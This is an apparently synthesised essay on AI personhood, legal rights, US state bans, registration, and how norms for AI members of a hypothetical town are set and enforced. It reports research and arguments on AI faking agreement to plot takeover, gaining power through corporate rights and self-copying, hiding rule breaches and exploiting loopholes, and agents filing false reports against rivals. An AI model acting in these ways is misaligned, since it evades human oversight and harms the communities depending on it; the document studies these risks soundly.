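The last option leaves most of the practical questions open. The archivist would have claims in its own right, but the town still wouldn't know whether those include a vote or an equal share of the power. It would also be hard to tell whether the archivist has a sense of justice, because an AI moved by justice and one that behaves fairly only while people are watching would look the same for a long time. A sense of justice is hidden, as feelings are, but thirty years of conduct, some of it under temptation, would be better evidence of the archivist's fairness than of its feelings.

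### Granting rights and duties piece by piece

Leibo and colleagues ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give to which AIs, rather than what property makes something a person. They base this approach on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. She and Edella Schlager showed that property is a bundle of rights that can be held separately, so someone might have the right to use land but not to sell it.

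Some bundles of obligations consist mainly of what an entity owes to others, as with the personhood of a ship that a court can seize to pay for damage. Others consist mainly of what people owe to the entity, as with the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017. This followed more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor with whom they have mutual obligations. Leibo and colleagues imagine families coming to feel something similar about an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries, messages and videos.

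On this approach, the delivery agent needs only a very small bundle, because the haulage company is already responsible for it. The archivist has no owner, so the town might require it to pay for any damage it causes from its own earnings. If several generations had come to depend on it, the town might also forbid anyone to delete it. The girl already has a partial bundle, since she can inherit a house but can't vote.

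This is probably the most practical of the three approaches, since the town can start with one or two rights and see what happens. It is less convincing as an account of which rights nobody may take away. Leibo and colleagues hold that personhood is always a collective decision, with no deeper fact behind it. The girl should not lose her standing because the town no longer finds it useful, but their view would allow that. And if AI members came to dominate the town's decisions, the humans' standing would depend on whether the AIs found it useful.

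### The case against admission

Hoel and Aguirre argue that AI should remain excluded from both existing kinds of personhood. Humans are natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, while companies are juristic persons, which have rights for practical convenience. Historians traditionally trace the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights as a fictional person, but that these differed from a human's because it had no soul.

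Their argument about the natural route starts from consciousness. They think humans deserve rights because each human is a single subject who lasts through time and whose experiences can be very good or very bad. They consider today's artificial neural networks unlikely to be conscious, given how they are built. Even a conscious network would have the wrong kind of consciousness, because it would not belong to a single lasting subject. The trend towards swarms makes such a subject even harder to find. If the delivery agent splits the morning's bookings among forty copies that all stop at noon, it is hard to identify anyone who could hold a right in the afternoon.

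Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require persistence, so both sides would exclude the delivery agent. They disagree about an archivist that lasts, reasons about justice and has its own aims but feels nothing. Hoel and Aguirre's view is persuasive for some rights, since protection from torture is pointless for something that cannot suffer. It is less persuasive for others, such as the right to have contracts enforced, which courts grant to companies even though companies feel nothing.

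The argument against the juristic route is that it could weaken human control over AIs, whether or not they are conscious. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, and an AI that ran one could use them all. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that American companies can spend money to influence elections, that people see human qualities in AIs far more readily than in companies, and that AIs can argue for their own rights. An AI archivist with a bank account could hire lawyers, fund candidates and pay for a campaign to give it more rights, whether or not it deserved them. If it ever got the vote, it could copy itself to gain more votes. Hoel sees rights as freedom from control, so any right granted to an AI takes some control away from humans.

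Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, also expects pressure of this kind. Ehrett observes that Americans historically reserved rights such as free speech for humans. But lawyers reason by analogy, and the rights of corporations give them one plausible argument for AI personhood.

AI companies might be the first to benefit from giving AI systems rights. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI over a fourteen-year-old who had spent months talking to its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. The company relied on its users' rights, not the chatbot's, but a chatbot with its own rights could give its maker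 a further defence.

Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of every AI system. They would require AIs to be registered and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, which Hoel explains in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026). Engineers would design systems that would not be conscious under any current or future theory of consciousness, so that people could deny them personhood with a clear conscience. This would be useful if it worked, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure about future theories. It also would not satisfy Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, since their artificial persons need not be conscious.

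### Whether rights mean losing control

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue that an AI with rights could still be controlled. Human rights law already lets officials restrict people's liberty for public safety, as in a quarantine, particularly when the restriction is reversible or does relatively little harm. Alexander and Simon say officials could suspend an AI on similar grounds, even if it were a natural person with a right to go on existing, as long as they stored its weights and state and gave it due process. Permanently deleting it would be much harder to justify.

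This answers the legal objection well. People in quarantine still have rights, so having rights can't mean being free from all control. It answers the practical worry less well, because a legal power to suspend the archivist helps only if someone can carry out the suspension, and an archivist with money and good lawyers could make each one slow and expensive.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues the opposite, that denying rights to AIs is what makes them dangerous. If developers force an AI to profess human values but don't let it apply those values to itself, it has a reason to fake agreement and plot a takeover. The paper proposes giving the AI a right to modify itself and protection from any outside interference without its consent. But that protection would rule out the off-switch, so the town could not accept both arguments. Suspension seems the safer choice for now, because the residents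 can't tell an AI with good values from one that is pretending, and a pretender would want that protection just as much.

A more modest reply is to grant only a few rights. Alexander and Lucius Caviola, writing for AI Frontiers, suggest that lawmakers worried about AI power could ban only AI voting, or AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. They also note that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status. Salib and Goldstein argue that property and contracts could also give an AI a reason to keep the peace.

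The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* draws a similar distinction between thin personhood, which covers owning, contracting and suing, and the thick personhood of citizens. The institute, whose president is Aguirre, sees the greater danger in the thick kind. The history of companies gives some support to each side. Companies can hardly ever vote in public elections, so it is possible to limit the rights that come with personhood. But a few Delaware towns, such as Fenwick Island, let companies that own property there vote in local elections. American companies also started with thin personhood and later won free speech rights, with only human lawyers to argue for them.

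### State laws against AI personhood

Four US states bar every AI system from legal personhood, whatever its abilities. Idaho was the first, in July 2022. Its statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that environmental elements, "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Corporations and other bodies that the state already recognised keep their status. So if the town were in Idaho, it could not make the archivist a legal person, however well the archivist did on any test.

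The Idaho law predates ChatGPT, and AI was almost an afterthought in it. The debate was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* traces the Idaho law and Utah's 2024 law to a belief that granting personhood to anything other than *Homo sapiens* dilutes human rights. Utah's list of non-persons also includes land, plants, atmospheric gases and the weather. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, treats both laws as a backlash against movements to strengthen the legal position of animals, nature and possible conscious AIs, and expects more such laws.

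North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, worried instead that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out Congress and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. Tennessee is the fourth state.

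Newer bills deal with AI directly and often make claims about its mind. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare all AI systems "non-sentient entities" in state law and prevent any of them from being a person or a spouse. Ohio's bill, as quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, defines AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike thinking, including any future superintelligence. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules by its December deadline. In March 2026, the Oklahoma House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2.

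Alexander, of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, examined the bills with Austin Smith and Caviola in *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026). In a summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, they write that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and that legislators coordinated across state lines. Hardly anyone organised against the bills, and experts on AI or consciousness had little input.

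They sympathise with some of the motives, which include religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable, but they doubt that the bills would help much. A child can become just as attached to a chatbot that is legally a non-person. Courts can already hold several parties liable for one harm, so a blanket ban does not make companies more accountable. And a legislature cannot settle by vote whether a machine is conscious. They are undecided on personhood itself and mainly want lawmakers to keep their options open.

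The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes further and objects that each law closes the question permanently, but these are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. Critics of bans also underrate that a ban may be easier to reverse than a grant of rights. If the archivist turned out to deserve rights, Idaho could grant them late, though the delay would do the archivist some harm. A state that granted rights too early to a system good at acquiring power might not be able to take them back.

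However, Alexander and Caviola point out that the enacted laws don't address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. A state could refuse to recognise any AI as a person and still let one run a company with all of a company's rights, which is the possibility that worries Hoel and Aguirre most.

### Registering an AI member

If the town admits an AI, it has to be able to find that AI again. Leibo and colleagues call this addressability. An addressable entity has a stable name that others can use to identify it, contact it and hold it to its obligations. Humans can be identified by their bodies and identity papers, and companies by an entry in a register, a designated agent and a headquarters. An AI could also register with an authority, or it could have a cryptographic address. With a cryptographic address, it would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone could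 check the signatures using the matching public key.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds the same key as last month, but not that the AI is the same, because an operator could retrain or replace it and pass on the key. The register would therefore also need a digital fingerprint of the AI's weights, a record of its stored memory and a duty to report changes. The town would then have to decide which changes make the AI a new applicant. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's conditions for persistence offer a reasonable guide. The archivist's membership could continue after an update that made it faster but kept its memory, commitments and character, while an update that wiped its memory and gave it new aims should require it to apply again.

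Keys also don't prove that applicants are distinct, since one operator can generate a thousand keys in moments. If each registration brought an equal share of the power, a member that registered a thousand times in a society with about 110 other members would hold about 90% of it. Officials can check that each human has one body, but an AI has nothing similar to check.

One substitute is a deposit that an applicant loses if the town discovers that its registration is a duplicate. Suppose a false registration is worth g to the cheat if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the town detects it with probability q. The deposit D makes cheating unprofitable when

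D > g(1 − q) / q

If g is 100 units and the town catches one duplicate in five, a deposit of just over 400 is enough. If a more capable AI hides its copies so well that the town catches only one in fifty, the deposit has to exceed 4,900, which honest applicants may be unable to afford.

When AIs have owners, giving the allowance to the owner is simpler. The haulage company's delivery agents would all share its allowance, whether it ran one or a thousand. The company would also sign for them and pay for any damage, which largely meets Hoel and Aguirre's demand that a human stay in control.

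This works badly for the archivist, because nobody owns it. The town could look for a resident or company willing to act as its guarantor. The girl's parents do something similar for her, but they have to act in her interests. A guarantor who also owned the archivist could use it for profit and suppress any claim it made against them. So if the archivist might be a person, its guarantor should probably not be its owner.

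Otherwise, the town could require the archivist to carry insurance, and a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, as Leibo and colleagues suggest. But a court can arrest software only if officials can find and shut down every copy. If the archivist had become too capable for them to do that, a guarantor might still pay for the damage it caused but could do little to prevent it.

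## How behavioural norms are set and learned

An AI that has just joined the town has to learn what the other members expect of it. Suppose the power station can supply 330 kilowatts at night, which is 3 for each of the 110 members, and members expect one another to stay within that share between ten in the evening and six in the morning. The archivist wants to re-index thirty years of records overnight, which takes 20 kilowatts. It can look up how much electricity is available, but it can't look up whether the other members would object to its using that much.

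### How a norm comes to hold

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast have modelled how such expectations take hold, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies their model to AI agents. In the model, some person or process first classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A council can do this by passing a rule, but it can also happen through years of grumbling about heavy night-time users, until everyone knows roughly what is acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast use the term "classification institution" for both.

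Members then have to learn the classification. They can read the council's notice, or they can watch who gets complaints and for what.

The norm holds once members also expect others to act on the classification. Most punishment in the model is informal and comes from people the breach did not harm, who mock the offender, criticise them or stop doing business with them. If the baker expects to lose customers for running the ovens at midnight, the baker will leave them off. Courts depend on similar expectations, because a ruling has no effect unless police and other officials choose to carry it out.

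Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. Hadfield and Weingast also ask why people bother to punish, and how a whole group comes to punish the same things. The group needs a single classification of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that everyone uses. If the residents follow the council's notice and the AI members follow their developers' manuals, some will treat a draw of 5 kilowatts as an offence and others will treat it as normal, so nobody can predict the response. It is still unclear why people punish at all. They may have an innate taste for it, expect blame for letting offenders off, or want to show that the rules still have support. The last two reasons don't depend on human psychology, so AI members could have them too.

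The model assumes that members have something to lose when others disapprove. An AI member that needed nothing from its neighbours could learn the cap perfectly and still ignore it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore separates competence from compliance. A competent agent predicts what others will punish and avoids the penalties, while a compliant one follows the community's classification even when nobody would catch a breach. The proposed measure of compliance counts an agent's punishable acts, whether or not anyone punished them, and compares the total with that of an agent that follows the norms. If the archivist exceeds the cap on six nights in a month and the neighbours notice once, it is punished for one breach, but its count is six. A more capable AI would probably be better at hiding its breaches, so the town could learn less from a clean record.

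### Why a fixed list falls behind

A developer could try to spare the archivist this work by training it on a list of the town's values. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that such a list is not enough, because norms differ between groups, leave gaps and keep changing. One of her examples is an image generator that has learned not to draw only white men, and applies this rule to a picture of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know that the rule doesn't fit that picture, or would ask what the picture was for.

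She makes a similar objection to constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. National constitutions contain open-ended phrases such as "due process", and they work because courts keep deciding what those phrases mean, under further rules about who may argue and what counts as evidence. A model that has only the document lacks the courts and rules that make up most of the system.

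The Knight First Amendment Institute essay imagines an AI agent that buys stock for a large retailer, following instructions about price, quality and reliability. A local politician asks it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. The instructions don't cover this, and longer ones would still leave gaps because nobody can foresee every case. The essay proposes "model specification institutions" to fill these gaps. Panels chosen by democratic procedures, similar to jury selection, would maintain a written standard, publish worked examples and answer agents' questions as they arose. The archivist could ask a panel whether rescuing a failing database justifies going over the cap.

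A panel of residents could not answer thousands of questions an hour, so the essay suggests software that predicts the panel's verdicts and is regularly checked against real ones. This is sensible, but the software would then do most of the classifying. The residents would have to choose the test cases themselves, or the norms could drift towards whatever the software predicted.

Hadfield would rather build AI that can join an unfamiliar group and work out its norms, as people do when they move abroad. These would include what she calls silly rules, which do nothing directly for anyone's welfare and can't be deduced from general principles. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even the best learner will break it at least once. That matters little if the mistake is a rude remark, but it could do real damage if the AI member runs the water pumps.

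### Habit and precedent

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to habit. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A behaviour becomes a norm when people, strangers as well as friends, by convention approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. People can put explicit norms into words, as they do with laws and proverbs, but they can't precisely state implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, even though they agree when someone gets it wrong.

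Appropriate behaviour also depends on the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues think people handle this largely by completing patterns. Someone in a new situation draws on remembered examples to predict what a person like them would do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. If this is right, a model trained on human writing could learn norms that nobody has listed. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about a cleaning robot that had to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and many expected this kind of common sense to be hard to specify. Language models can now make this distinction without anyone specifying it.

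That answers part of Hadfield's worry. But a model learns from past text, so its training could cover sweet wrappers thoroughly and still miss a cap that the town adopted last week. Members who act more often also set more precedents. If the ten AI members come to handle most of the town's purchases and letters, they will set most of its new precedents, and the residents may find that the norms have changed without anyone deciding to change them.

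### The case for written rules

The Hadfield and Weingast model itself supports writing rules down. A classification can coordinate punishment only if it is clear, general, stable and neutral. People need to know in advance what their neighbours will object to. These requirements are close to those the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set for the rule of law. A written rule can also change on a known date with little disruption, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory.

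Writing norms down is more valuable when members differ in ability, because unwritten norms favour whoever is best at interpreting them. An AI archivist that remembers every council meeting from the past thirty years would beat any resident in an argument about what the town has always accepted. But if the norm is a written limit, such as 3 on a meter, any resident can check whether the reading exceeds it.

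Written rules work less well against members who look for loopholes. If the cap allows each member 3 kilowatt-hours in any hour, an AI could use its whole allowance by drawing 180 kilowatts for one minute and nothing for the other 59. Two members doing this at the same time would need 360 kilowatts, more than the station can supply. The council could add a limit on momentary use, but a capable member might then find another loophole. So the town needs both written rules and a body with the authority to rule that a trick like this breaks the cap.

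### Writing the night cap for a machine

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, developed a way of writing norms that software can act on. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, designed it for an ocean observatory where thousands of scientists, teachers and laboratories would share instruments for thirty years. Nobody there had authority over everyone else, and nearly all the original software would become obsolete, so the rules could not depend on any one program. Every norm has the same form, which Singh sets out in *Governing Sociotechnical Systems*:

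Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent)

The subject of a norm is the party whose conduct is at issue, and the object is the other party. The context is the organisation whose rules apply. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the act or outcome it concerns.

*Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) defines four of Singh's types of norm. A commitment binds the subject to bring about an outcome, a prohibition forbids it, and an authorisation permits it. A power lets the subject change an existing norm. *Noe* (2021), a paper on simulated agents that react emotionally to breaches of norms, adds the sanction, such as Alice scolding Bob for jumping a queue.

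The night cap needs all five. The context is the town in every row.

| Type | Subject | Object | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Each member | The town | It is between 22:00 and 06:00 | Drawing more than 3 kW |
| Commitment | The town | Each member | The member is keeping to the cap | Supplying up to 3 kW all night |
| Authorisation | A member with medical equipment | The town | A doctor's certificate is on file | Drawing up to 5 kW |
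| Power | The grid officer | The town | Output falls below 330 kW | Lowering the cap for that night |
| Sanction | Any member | The town | The member has broken the cap | Losing part of next month's allowance |

A program can check each row against a clock, a meter and a few records. It can also track a norm from its creation until it is satisfied or violated, as Singh (2025) shows in the lecture slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*. The town makes its commitment to the archivist when the archivist registers. The commitment takes effect on any night when the archivist keeps to the cap. By six in the morning the town has satisfied it or, if the supply failed at three, violated it. The archivist and its neighbours can query the same record, so they have less to argue about.

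The 2025 slides list only four types and define a sanction as a commitment by whoever imposes it. In their health data example, a third improper disclosure within a year obliges the enforcing party to impose a penalty within ten days. This approach would suit a town with powerful members, because a council too frightened to penalise one of them would itself be breaking a norm.

Singh gives a practical reason for leaving members able to break a norm, which is that they sometimes need to. A car insurer might require mechanics to get approval for any part costing more than $500. If software blocked every unapproved order, mechanics could not order an urgent part without waiting for approval. Similarly, the ocean observatory's rules would excuse a researcher who broke an agreement by telling the press about a hidden algae bloom, because the disclosure protected public health. A resident with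 a sick child could also run a second heater at night and explain in the morning. But a circuit breaker is better for the 180-kilowatt surge, because a later explanation would not help a hundred homes that had already spent a January night without heating.

### Whether humans and AI should have the same norms

The same cap for everyone still affects members unequally. In a cold week, a resident who can't run a heater may be in danger, while the archivist can usually put off its re-indexing until morning. AI members also have abilities that might justify extra duties.

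One norm for AI members is a duty to disclose that they are AIs. A resident who gets a persuasive letter about the budget may want to know whether it came from a neighbour or from a machine that sent every household a different version. Another is a limit on speed. If spare night-time power goes on sale at ten, the AI members can buy all of it before a resident can place an order. The town could collect orders for an hour and then share the power out, a rule that would apply equally to everyone but affect only the fastest buyers. Copying may need its own rule, since an AI member could multiply its share of the power by starting more copies of itself. A resident who has a child also adds a claimant, but only one at a time, and the child is a separate person. The town could require an AI member to declare its copies and keep them all within one allowance.

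The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that AI agents acting for others should not press their trading partners to support or abandon a political party, because the agents are not citizens with views of their own.

One objection is that special duties for one kind of member violate equal treatment by creating a lower class. If the archivist is a person in Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's sense, "because you are an AI" is not a much better reason than "because you are a foreigner". The town could meet part of this objection by attaching duties to abilities or roles. In Singh's organisations, each role already carries its own privileges and liabilities, whoever fills it. Similarly, a rule requiring any member who can act in several places at once to declare it would also cover a resident who runs fifty AI delegates.

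A rule can be worded neutrally and still be unfair. If AI members wrote the rules, they could propose that an objection to the budget lapses unless its author answers questions within one second. The rule would not mention humans, but no human could answer in time. A better test is whether a duty addresses a real risk from the ability it covers and no lighter duty would work as well. Requiring members to declare their copies probably passes this test, but the one-second rule clearly fails it.

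### Whether people apply human norms to machines

A disclosure duty could disadvantage AI members if people treat known machines worse. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in five online studies with 7,917 people. In the main game, a Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary who has none. A Punisher can give up a quarter of their money to take away half of a selfish Helper's. A Trustor then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples before it arrives, and the player chooses how much to return. Bots could take any role except Trustor, and the players knew when they were dealing with one.

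Among human Helpers, 86% shared with a human but only 59% shared with a bot. Punishers punished 48% of the people who refused to share with a human and 27% of those who refused to share with a bot. Punishing someone for ignoring a human raised the share of money that Trustors sent by 21 percentage points, while punishing someone for ignoring a bot raised it by 5. However, Punishers punished selfish bots and selfish humans at similar rates (42% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). People seem to have expected bots to share while feeling less obliged to share with them. Residents with the same attitude might insist that the archivist keep to the cap but see little wrong in using the archivist's share themselves.

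Part of the problem was that Trustors were unsure what others thought. They gave more credit for sharing when they believed that most people approved of it. In one follow-up, Makovi and colleagues told Trustors that 93% of people in an earlier study thought Helpers should share, and the trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 to 55 points. In another, a similar message raised the trust that humans gained by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points. Each study found only one of these two effects, so the evidence is only suggestive. It fits Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on what members expect of one another. The council might therefore be able to strengthen a new norm just by publishing a survey showing that most people approve of it.

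Two experiments from 2026 found no bias of this kind. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one computer program. The researchers told some groups that the program was a human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and could put some into a common pot, which grew by half before the four players shared it equally. Average contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The label changed the average by less than 5 tokens, if at all.

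In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before play raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated 76% of the time, and the gap between human and AI partners had almost disappeared by the last three games. No humans played each other without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a bias against the AI or there was none to begin with.

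The results probably differ because the games differed in who received the money. A Helper who shared with a bot gave money to a program. In the common pot, each token contributed became 1.5 tokens, and three quarters of that went to humans. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an experiment with 1,198 people that participants returned a machine's favours much more readily when they knew that a human would receive its earnings.

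Players in the common-pot game also saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much the supposed AI had given. Contributions hardly differed even between groups whose program gave everything and groups whose program gave nothing, so it is not surprising that an AI label made no clear difference either.

GPT-5.2's partners could see each of its choices, but they had to go on playing with it. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. A player earned 30 from mutual cooperation, 37 from cheating a cooperator and 17 when both cheated. If cheating once ends cooperation for good, it doesn't pay as long as the chance of another round is at least

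(37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35

So even a selfish player had good reason to cooperate, whereas the Helpers never met their bot again. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of talking from the effect of meeting again. Its 1,152 participants chatted before each round but had a new partner every time. People cooperated less with an AI that always cooperated than with other humans, perhaps because they could cheat it without consequences. Only AI agents that balanced their own interest with the common interest, and occasionally broke a promise, got as much cooperation as humans did.

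The archivist will deal with the same neighbours every night and can talk to them, which should help it. But familiarity may make people less watchful. Anwar and Georgalos estimated the strategies of people who chatted every round. About 40% of those with a human partner seemed to copy the partner's last move, while about 40% of those with the AI seemed to cooperate whatever it did, though there were too few betrayals to be sure. Across the games with the AI, players also carried out only about half their threats to punish. Residents who behaved this way might be slow to respond if a reliable AI member changed after an update.

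The town also has to decide whether to publish each member's meter readings or only the total. Publishing only the total would make it harder for residents to single out the AI members for worse treatment, but nobody would know who had broken the cap.

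## How norms are enforced

Suppose the archivist runs its re-indexing at two in the morning and draws 20 kilowatts, when the night cap is 3. Somebody has to notice the breach and decide whether the archivist had an excuse. The penalty has to leave the archivist worse off, and it needs a way to challenge a mistake. A member much more capable than the others can cause trouble at each of these steps.

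### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational person keeps a rule when the expected penalty is more than the gain from breaking it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply the same idea to AI agents. If g is the gain from a breach, p the chance that it leads to a penalty and S the size of the penalty, the penalty deters when

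pS ≥ g

Suppose running the job overnight is worth 10 units to the archivist. If the town catches one breach in five, the penalty has to be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50 units to deter the archivist. But if the town can take only 30 units from the archivist, it has to catch at least 10 / 30 of the breaches, or one in three.

A more capable member can change all three numbers. It may gain more from the same breach, hide it better and keep more of its property out of reach. If the archivist learned to make its load look like the water pumps' load and the town caught only 5% of its breaches, the penalty would have to be 200.

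The size of the penalty relative to the gain also matters when the victim is an AI. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a legal system that counts an AI as 15% of a person because its personhood is uncertain, and reduces penalties to match. Someone who cheated the AI would face only 15% of the normal penalty. Cheating would therefore be profitable even if every cheater were caught, unless the normal penalty was more than about 6.7 times the gain.

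### What an AI can lose

Losing computing power is probably the most direct penalty for an AI, because it needs computing power to do almost anything. The town could cut the archivist's allowance from 3 kilowatts to 2 for a month. A fine works if the AI has a use for money and the town can take money from its account. If the AI is only a delegate, its owner pays the fine and so has a reason to correct or replace the AI.

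A bad reputation harms an AI only if it can't register again under a new name. The town could also withdraw permissions, for example by letting the archivist read the public accounts but not alter them. This limits the harm the archivist can do next, whether or not it minds losing the permission. Suspension is the most drastic penalty short of expulsion or deletion.

Copies can weaken any of these penalties. If the archivist splits its job among ten copies and the town fines only the one it catches, the other nine keep their share of the gain. The penalty has to apply to the account and permissions that all the copies share.

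### Whether anyone checks

If the town publishes every meter reading, all 110 members can see that the archivist is drawing 20 kilowatts, but each may assume that someone else will deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found it in teams of AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

Researchers asked a single agent and a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, to write a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents ran on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would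 meet the 95% target, would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's ability and its record when working alone therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave.

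Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often. When they discovered that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

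The town could likewise put one member in charge of the night cap, with access to every meter and the authority to act on what it finds. This should help against neglect. It is less clear whether it would help against deceit, because the agents in these teams were all cooperating and none tried to hide anything from the safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

### Judging reports from other members

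An inspector can't watch everything, so the town will partly depend on members reporting one another. This lets a dishonest member attack its rivals by reporting them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this problem in three simulated settings. Marketing agents competed for votes from social media users, chatbots competed to give the answers that users preferred, and fishing companies shared a lake. The agents had rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report anyone who broke them. In the simplest scheme, a single report removed the reported agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

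Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some of these ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. Others were told to win at all costs and, in some versions, to misuse the reports. The specially trained agents had no such instructions, yet they filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In the marketing and chatbot games, honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing game, the trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because agents that overfished left them fewer fish to catch.

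Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other schemes. In one, a small language model checked each report before removing anyone. Another also removed the reporter if the report failed the check. The remaining two kept a running estimate of each reporter's reliability,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + w)

where v is the number of valid reports a member has filed and w is the weight of its false ones. In the milder version, each false report adds 1 to w. In the stricter one, the first false report adds k, the next adds 2k, the one after that adds 3k, and so on.

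A new member starts with a reliability of 2/3. When members report someone, the scheme adds up their reliabilities and the check takes place once the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new member is enough. If k is 3, a member's reliability drops to 1/3 after one false report, and two such members would have to report the same target to trigger a check. Each would need six valid reports to get back to 2/3, or 18 if it had filed two false reports. In the milder version, two valid reports make up for each false one, so a dishonest member can build up its reliability on easy cases and then file a false report against a rival.

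The table shows how the five schemes did against the specially trained agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Scheme | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove reporters who are wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability estimate, milder version | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
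| Reliability estimate, stricter version | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The stricter reliability estimate came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent, though no scheme was best in all of them. Removing reporters who were wrong worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot game above. This scheme treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. A town that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with the stricter reliability estimate.

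### Warnings, fines and suspensions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had managed a shared resource for generations usually began with a mild penalty and increased it for repeat offenders. A mild first penalty does little harm if the breach was an accident, and the offender learns from it that others are watching.

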